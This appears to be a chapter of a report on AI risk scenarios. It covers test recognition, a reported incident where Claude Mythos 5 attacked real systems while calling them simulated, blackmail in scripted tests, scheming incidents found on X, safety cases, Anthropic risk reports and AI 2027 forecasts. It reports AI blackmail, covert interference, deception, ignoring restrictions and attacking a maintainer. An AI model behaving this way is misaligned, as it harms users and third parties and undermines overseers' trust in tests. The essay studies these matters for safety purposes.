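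Testers sometimes sort runs by whether the model wrote that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this in 12 of its 20 runs with the training experiment. It interfered covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to mean much, and a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Tests that turned out to be real

An accident in 2026 made it possible to compare scripted behaviour with real behaviour. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

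In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later decided that this was a mistake. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence out of context were much more likely to recognise the systems as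 real.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but described the people as bots or actors.

The incident shows that a tester would be wrong to conclude from those runs alone that b is zero and that Mythos 5 is harmless whenever it takes a situation to be real. The model also called the real internet a simulation, so its good behaviour in situations it called real did not protect the people whose systems it attacked. Here test recognition, or something resembling it, went with worse behaviour, the opposite of what seems to have happened with Sonnet 4.5. A measured rate can therefore be too high or too low, and testers may not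 know which.

One weakness of the simulation is that an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often real work creates similar conditions. Another is that the models were correct when they called the environment fake. The comparison still exposes a gap in the earlier tests. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 did severe harm in only 39% of simulated runs.

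Anthropic's explanation is that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The researchers had omitted this kind of case, much as the pruned fault tree omitted the ignition. The earlier tests all recorded real models' responses, but only to situations that somebody had thought of.

### Models that repeat stories

A model may also misbehave in a script because it was trained on similar stories. Anthropic blames Claude's blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the script as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it in the way that stories in its training data typically continue.

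In a script about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model may have stepped out of the character that its safety training taught it. Training models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably, together with documents about the principles Claude should follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

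This shows that stories can influence how a model behaves in a scripted test. It is weaker evidence that stories about evil AI caused the original behaviour, since good examples might improve behaviour whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which features of the stories matter. Whether stories about evil AI cause bad behaviour matters to writers of failure scenarios, because a published story about an AI that hides flaws in grid software could end up in the training data of a model that writes such software.

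If models blackmail people only in melodramatic situations, the measured rate would greatly overstate the danger in a typical office. But such situations do sometimes occur in real offices. Companies replace their software, employees have affairs, and a model that handles all of a company's email might learn about both in the same week. The role-playing explanation is therefore mainly a reason to expect that these situations will be rare, not that models will behave well when they arise.

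### Looking for scheming in ordinary use

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems, because no researcher scripted them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept many of the criticisms of scripted tests and look for such incidents on the social network X. They collected almost 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. AI models filtered the posts and scored the evidence in them from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents with a score of at least 5 as scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. A fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues work, paid for the research.

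Most of the evidence was fairly weak. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, which meant the behaviour was minor, the evidence was incomplete or the report was not fully credible. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In that case, a volunteer who maintains a widely used Python library rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. This is the closest real counterpart to the blackmail test, because the agent put personal pressure on someone who was blocking its goal.

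The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that the first filter flagged as possible reports of scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so the increase doesn't simply reflect more talk about the subject. But the researchers didn't know how many tasks people gave to AI agents. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the rate per task would not have risen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the cause could be more use of agents, more reporting, more capable models or a greater tendency to scheme.

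Scheming was also hard to distinguish from incompetence. In some of the worst incidents, agents deleted databases or whole drives, possibly because they misunderstood an instruction. X probably over-represents programmers too, and many companies would not let employees post about such incidents. The data are good evidence that agents sometimes deceive users and ignore restrictions in ordinary work, but they can't be used to estimate a rate comparable to the 96% from the blackmail test.

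Some of the posts also showed models mistaking ordinary use for a test. In one, Gemini's written reasoning described a genuine request as a test or a role-playing exercise. A model that is less careful when it thinks a situation isn't real could therefore do harm if it makes this mistake with an actual user.

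## Scenarios in safety cases and official risk assessments

Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of Anthropic's simulated runs, but a grid operator couldn't decide from that figure alone whether to let the model write its software. The operator would also need to know who checks the model's work, how quickly staff could undo a mistake, and how often the model would face situations like those in the test. A safety case combines such evidence in one argument, and its author relies on scenarios to decide what evidence to collect.

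### From a claim down to its evidence

The author starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until she can support each with evidence. A short case for the power-grid software might look like this:

**Top claim: flaws in the software will cause a blackout less than once in 100 years.**

- **Auditors find hidden flaws before the software goes into service.** Evidence: they found 95 of 100 flaws that engineers had planted.
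- **The operator installs only audited software.** Evidence: the installation records.
- **If a flaw gets through, staff can disconnect an overloaded line by hand.** Evidence: they did it in four minutes during a drill.

The safety case covers hidden flaws only because its author imagined a model that hides them. A stolen password could cause the same blackout, but the case doesn't mention that possibility. The engineers planted flaws to represent those an adversarial model would hide, but the planted flaws may be easier to find. The drill also depends on a scenario. Staff who need four minutes on a quiet morning in March may need much longer on a July afternoon when six lines overload at once.

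The 95 flaws and the four minutes are measurements, but the top claim depends just as much on the assumption that they apply to real flaws and real emergencies.

### A worked example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a much fuller case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give an amateur meaningful help in causing large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, which it might state in deaths per year. The developer's three main claims are that only one pathway to harm could push the risk over the threshold, that the safeguards and company policies keep the risk from that pathway below it, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

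The list of hazards first appears in the safety case with the claim about a single pathway. Clymer and colleagues do not name the pathway, although some of their evidence is about pathogens. The developer supports the claim with experts' assessment of the model's dangerous capability tests. If the experts overlooked a pathway, nothing later in the case would reveal the omission.

The attacker is a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The rest of the case covers only novices, so the developer also has to rule out dangerous help to a trained biologist.

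To find out how well the safeguards would hold a novice back, the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past them and records how long this takes. It then adds the delay to the time an attack would need. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that an attack succeeds after t days with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with a protected one. If the attacker makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then:

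**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

The attacker has the same chance of success as before but has to work longer. Someone who needs 60 answers and asks three questions a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40 days, he finishes in 60 days.

The effect on risk depends on how many attackers would carry on for that long. Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and anyone who gets all 60 answers has a 5% chance of success. If 80% of them would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 60, the safeguards cut the expected number of successful attacks from 0.4 a year to 0.05. If 30% would persist for 60 days, the safeguards cut it only to 0.15. The red team can measure the 40-day delay, but the developer has to ask experts to guess how many attackers would persist, because it can't survey them.

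The last scenario describes how the developer responds when a safeguard fails. Someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the assistant to answer anything, and it spreads. Clymer and colleagues simulated this many times and found that, with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month, so it has time to spare. But Clymer and colleagues describe the one month as arbitrary, and with other settings the risk could cross the threshold much sooner. A month would be too slow against an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave threats that fast as an open question.

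| Part of the case | What a developer could measure | What it would still have to suppose |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway to harm | The model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities | No other pathway could exceed the threshold |
| Attacker | How long the red team takes to evade the safeguards | Novices are less skilled than the red team, and few would persist |
| Harmful requests | How many of them the assistant answers | Real attackers would ask for similar things |
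| Response to a jailbreak | How quickly the company has fixed earlier ones | It will fix the next one before an attack succeeds |

Because the developer is hypothetical, nobody has run the tests. Even in a completed version, four steps would rest on "expert assessment" alone, including the claim that the numbers in the risk calculation are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. They are probably right, because a critic who doubts the 10% figure in the example above can replace it with 30% and see how the estimated risk changes.

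### Hazards that the author leaves out

A developer that writes its own hazard list can fill it with dangers that its safeguards defeat. It doesn't have to be dishonest to do this, since people think most readily of the dangers they have prepared for. Suppose the hazards on the list account for 80% of the real risk, and the safeguards stop 99% of that. The share of the original risk that remains is:

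**0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 20.8%**

Improving the safeguards to stop 99.9% of the listed risk would lower the total only to about 20.1%. The developer would do better to look for missing hazards, but the improved safeguards would look more impressive in the safety case.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself encourages *confirmation bias*. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, first published in 2011, she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. People who set out to show that the same system is unsafe would look elsewhere. In the 2014 mailing-list exchange *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Rae and Ladkin discussed her suggestion that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts the mindset of the people presenting it, when the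 regulator ought to be their adversary. The regulator would then be like Koehler and Harvey's overconfident observers, who saw only the answer that someone else had chosen.

Ladkin was unconvinced and asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, civil aviation's "DERs" don't "suffer from it in spades". These are engineers whom the American regulator authorises to approve technical data on its behalf, and many of them work for the manufacturers. Aviation's safety record makes this a good question. But those engineers check designs against detailed rules developed partly in response to a century of crashes, so a manufacturer has much less freedom to choose which hazards to consider. The question also looked stronger in 2014 than it did after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when investigators criticised the approval work that the regulator had delegated to Boeing.

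Another message from the same mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), adds that a safety argument can be "full of holes" even when the system is acceptably safe. A bad safety case is a reason to withhold confidence in a system, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in a later speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), that fuel had leaked and an exposed hot pipe had ignited it.

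The Nimrod already had a safety case when the fire happened. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recounts that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The safety case was completed 18 months before the fire and was the best opportunity anyone had to prevent the accident, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

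He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look hard for hazards, and the safety case became a form-filling exercise.

Thirty years without a loss is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fault would destroy one aircraft every 30 years on average, there is still about a 37% chance of no such loss in the first 30 years, so a clean record is only 2.7 times as likely without the fault as with it. The Nimrod's condition and use had also changed by 2005. Haddon-Cave pointed out that it was ageing and increasingly difficult to maintain, that the ministry kept extending its retirement date, and that the RAF was using it heavily in Kosovo and Afghanistan. Leveson's slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* list "Success can lead to failure"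 among the reasons why safety work is often wasted.

Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making anything safer. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that the ministry would have been better off without a safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

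Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, dismiss some objections to them, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also point out that people could question whether any safety activity works, and that most have little proof behind them. For AI, the obvious alternative is a list of fixed requirements like aviation's, but those requirements draw on a century of accidents, and AI has no comparable record.

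### Writing the doubts into the argument

Researchers in *assurance*, the study of how to justify confidence in a system, have tried to build opposition into the safety case itself. They ask the author to write down *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step in the argument might fail. The claim that auditors find hidden flaws could have three:

- **A doubt about the claim:** the auditors never test the software above 80% of the lines' rated load, so they would miss a flaw that takes effect at 95%.
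- **A doubt about the evidence:** the auditors knew that somebody had planted flaws that week, and looked harder than usual.
- **A doubt about the inference:** engineers planted the flaws, and a model might hide them better.

The author must either answer each doubt with evidence or leave it open where the regulator can see it. In this approach, called *eliminative argumentation*, confidence grows as she eliminates doubts. If the auditors found 95 of another 100 planted flaws, she would have twice as much supporting evidence, but all three doubts would remain. An unannounced trial at full load, with flaws written by a model, could remove all three.

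Some researchers record progress as a count, such as two doubts eliminated out of three. They call this *Baconian probability*, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, and it does not mean that the claim is 67% likely to be true. To estimate that probability, the regulator would have to judge how serious each doubt is. Suppose the claim is true unless at least one of the three doubts is right, and each doubt independently has a 10% chance of being right. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.9³, or 73%. If the author gathers evidence that cuts two of the doubts to 1% each, the probability rises to 0.99² × 0.9, or 88%.

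That calculation covers only the doubts on the list. If there is also a 20% chance of a fatal problem that nobody has written down, the probability can't exceed 80%, however thoroughly the author answers the listed doubts. A developer could also add ten trivial doubts and answer them all, which would improve its count from two out of three to 12 out of 13 without making the grid any safer. Defeaters therefore help most when somebody other than the developer can add to the list.

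Clymer and colleagues' example includes something close to a list of defeaters. The hypothetical developer claims that its model behaves in use as it does in evaluations, and names three ways this could fail: the model might misbehave very rarely, someone might have tampered with its training data, or it might be faking good behaviour. The developer then gives reasons to dismiss each one. It dismisses the last partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The example dates from May 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent ability to recognise tests cast doubt on its good results. A developer making the same argument now would need new evidence, but could tell from the list which reason to replace.

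### What the European Union requires

Scenario writing is now part of AI regulation. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

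Measure 2.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify, where "appropriate" covers both the number of scenarios and their level of detail. Signatories must then use the scenarios when they model how the harm could come about and estimate its likelihood and severity, so a scenario alone is not enough. The chapter also makes tests of the model integral to the assessment, and it often calls for state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out".

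The Code specifies four risks that every signatory must consider, but each company writes its own scenarios for them. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company could cover loss of control by imagining a model that tries to escape by copying itself to a server, and get an encouraging result because its safeguards happen to be good at preventing that. The Commission's AI Office could contest whether this choice is "appropriate", but its staff would have to think of the scenario the company left out.

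### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several long reports that resemble safety cases. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot, which examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company or its users. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. The team chose nine "representative" pathways to catastrophe, but safeguards against these nine are reassuring about other pathways only if the others resemble them. Bowman also found that studying a model in actual use exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

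Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models. Anthropic devotes about 12 pages to the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and about two to the claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the right dangers. The conclusions about particular pathways depend on the threat modeling claim. Still, stating it is better than leaving it unsaid, because a reviewer can challenge it directly.

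The most detailed outside review, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, concerns an earlier edition from February 2026. It covers the section on *automated R&D*, the scenario in which AI takes over research and speeds it up dangerously. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because the model could not yet replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

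METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on much private material, including the survey questions, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR objected mainly to the survey, which asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A 45% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low, but someone who estimated 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who estimated 1%. The answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two estimates.

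Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But people who misread a question can err in either direction, and checking only the alarming answers corrects only the errors that make a model look dangerous. The survey's wording may also have favored answers that made the model look less dangerous, since the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

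METR also disputed the scenario itself. Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of research, but drew a conclusion about every version of the scenario. METR described a milder case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could still accelerate enormously in that case, and the same dangers could follow.

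METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based that judgement largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The 2014 mailing-list message described the same situation, in which an argument has many gaps but the system it concerns is probably safe.

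The review led to fairly small changes. The original version of METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct this and add the word "modest" to its description of the assumed improvements, so METR dropped two objections from an updated version. It kept its objections to the answer scale and the narrow scenario.

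By the autumn the disagreement had become more serious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the August edition. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. This dispute matters even though both sides think the immediate danger is small, because a warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model crosses it.

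METR had much more access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data, but readers did not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and could not discuss. Because an outsider has seen the hidden evidence, readers need not assume the worst about it, as Milgrom's buyer would, but they do have to trust METR's interpretation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

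The August section on misalignment received a less thorough review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing from their review, but they had no independent way to find out what the company had left out of the report.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to act as an adversary. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to publish its disagreements is good evidence that it does not automatically approve what it reviews, though friendly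 reviewers might still overlook the same hazards as the company.

Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so it could not easily abandon outside review, but it can still choose who does the reviewing.

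## Forecast models and track records as support for a scenario

In April 2025, nobody could test the later chapters of *AI 2027* the way a grid operator can test software auditors, by planting flaws and counting how many they find. Kokotajlo and colleagues instead supported the scenario by citing "previous forecasting successes" and publishing a statistical model of when its central events might happen. Both could add evidence, because a model can produce a date its creators don't like and a prediction can publicly turn out to be wrong.

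### The model behind *AI 2027*

The model forecast when a company would build a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task that the best engineers at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, this happens in March 2027 and sets off rapid progress.

The simpler of the model's two methods extended a trend that METR had measured. METR times people on programming and research tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below a chosen level, here 80%. In early 2025 this *time horizon* was about 15 minutes, and the forecasters assumed it was doubling roughly every 4.5 months. They also had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and one said about six weeks while another said ten years. The model then repeatedly drew random values for most of these quantities from plausible ranges to produce a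 spread of arrival dates for the superhuman coder.

Much depended on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave 45% weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

**4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months**

However large n gets, the total never reaches 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

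The second method, which the forecasters preferred, began with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. It then added time for the gaps between doing well on a tidy test and doing an engineer's real job, such as the need to work on very large programs.

### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the 45-month figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes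 more capable, regardless of the date. That addresses the nanosecond example, but the date still depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later one shortens. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the infinite horizon would be 90 months away, and the original code treated the 10% as certain.

The data could not settle the shape of the curve either. METR then had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project liked this demonstration and said its own case relied mainly on a conceptual argument: an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on its horizon, so growth must outpace exponential at some point before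 such an AI exists. This is a good argument about the shape of the curve if such an AI is coming, but it gives little help with when growth will outpace exponential, and a forecast for 2027 depends on that timing.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the boost from AI tools at between 3% and 30%. The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug. Fixing that alone moved the middle estimate for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

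The write-up of the second method showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program never used the curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. One of them, Eli Lifland, said the curve had "informed" those dates. The group had also widely shared a graph as its prediction, but the graph did not come from the model.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With Lifland's settings, the corrections together moved the median estimate for a superhuman coder by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group regards shifts like this as normal in a young field and argues that intuition plus a model is better than intuition alone. That seems right as advice to forecasters, but the charts readers saw in April 2025 suggested far more precision than a model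 with errors this large could offer.

Kokotajlo says the team first set the story in 2027 based on his own judgement and a crude early version of the second method. Later modelling and new evidence moved his middle estimate to 2028, but 2027 was still his single most likely year, and rewriting the story would have taken a long time. He says the team would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. The model therefore did test the story, but leniently, since a 30% chance would pass as easily as 55%. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, a much weaker claim than many readers took away.

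### Better models and moving dates

The group has kept revising its forecasts, and since late 2025 it has mostly used a different milestone, the *automated coder*, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their individual figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

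| Forecast | Milestone | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| Same model after corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |

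The August update also includes a model simple enough to check by hand. It starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

**doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25**

At five months each, that takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.1 would push the date back to October 2029. The forecast depends on the starting uplift, which has to be measured because the model can't supply it.

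Lifland and his co-authors also used two other methods, one based on companies' revenue and one on time horizons, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but might still have been biased towards their existing views.

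Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The forecasters all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

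If they are right, the uncorrected date of August 2027 will be more accurate than the corrected one, but only by coincidence, because the uncorrected date came from a bug.

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, objects to backing scenarios with calculations. He compares *AI 2027* to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that forecast environmental collapse using a computer simulation called World3. Paul Ehrlich had already warned in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and Recht thinks World3 added charts and numbers to that kind of warning without making it sounder. He calls this "illusory objectivity". He also worries that quantified forecasts turn political choices into technical ones, so that people without the right expertise lose their say.

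Part of this applies to *AI 2027*. The RE-Bench curve made a forecast based mostly on judgement look as if it were based on data. But publishing the code let a stranger find the errors within a few months, which nobody could have done with Kokotajlo's intuition. Ehrlich's mistake about famine is also not evidence that a forecast about programming is wrong.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the future of AI year by year. It was published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and described chatbots that people would talk to for fun, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and a battle over computer chips between the United States and China. Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history"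 of the next four years. He worked on the sequel and is a friendly judge, but his description is fair.

Some events happened earlier than the post predicted. It placed export controls on chips in 2024, but the United States imposed broad ones in October 2022. It predicted that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already outplaying most people in 2022.

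Kokotajlo was most wrong about persuasion. He expected AI-driven propaganda to become so effective that the internet would split into territories, each with its own censorship. Nothing on that scale has happened, and an *AI 2027* author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

Few people published forecasts as detailed as Kokotajlo's in 2021, which makes the post's record harder to explain by luck. If each such forecast had a 5% chance of doing as well by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 14% with three forecasts and 92% with 50. The post is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was heading. He has pointed out that the sequel, *AI 2027*, attempts something harder. The 2021 post extended business as usual, while *AI 2027* does so for about two years before AI begins to transform its own development. He said it would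 be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the earlier post looks now.

### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace predicted in the scenario. Overall, the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

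| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was further off than the final score suggests, because the best score was already 72% when the group made the prediction. AI gained 2.5 points, less than a fifth of the predicted 13. The group also found that AI was speeding up software research less than in the story, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up already was at the start of 2025.

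In August, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put its pace at 70–90%. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, so readers can't tell from the two headline figures how much of the rise came from faster progress. There is a reasonable case for dropping old predictions when the aim is to measure current speed.

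They judged the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the story, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but they saw no sign of this. The leading Chinese models were only about four months behind the best American ones on one combined measure, fairly close to the six months in the story.

A tracker kept by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the AI Futures Project follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 its author rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable, and reported that the first three groups, 27 of the 53 or 51%, were doing well. That share rises to 61% if the predictions that weren't yet testable are left out, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are left out too. The author also found that risks were arriving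 earlier than the story predicted, while most capabilities were running late. For instance, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before a model in the story reaches that level. The tracker is only partly independent, because it uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as one of its reference points.

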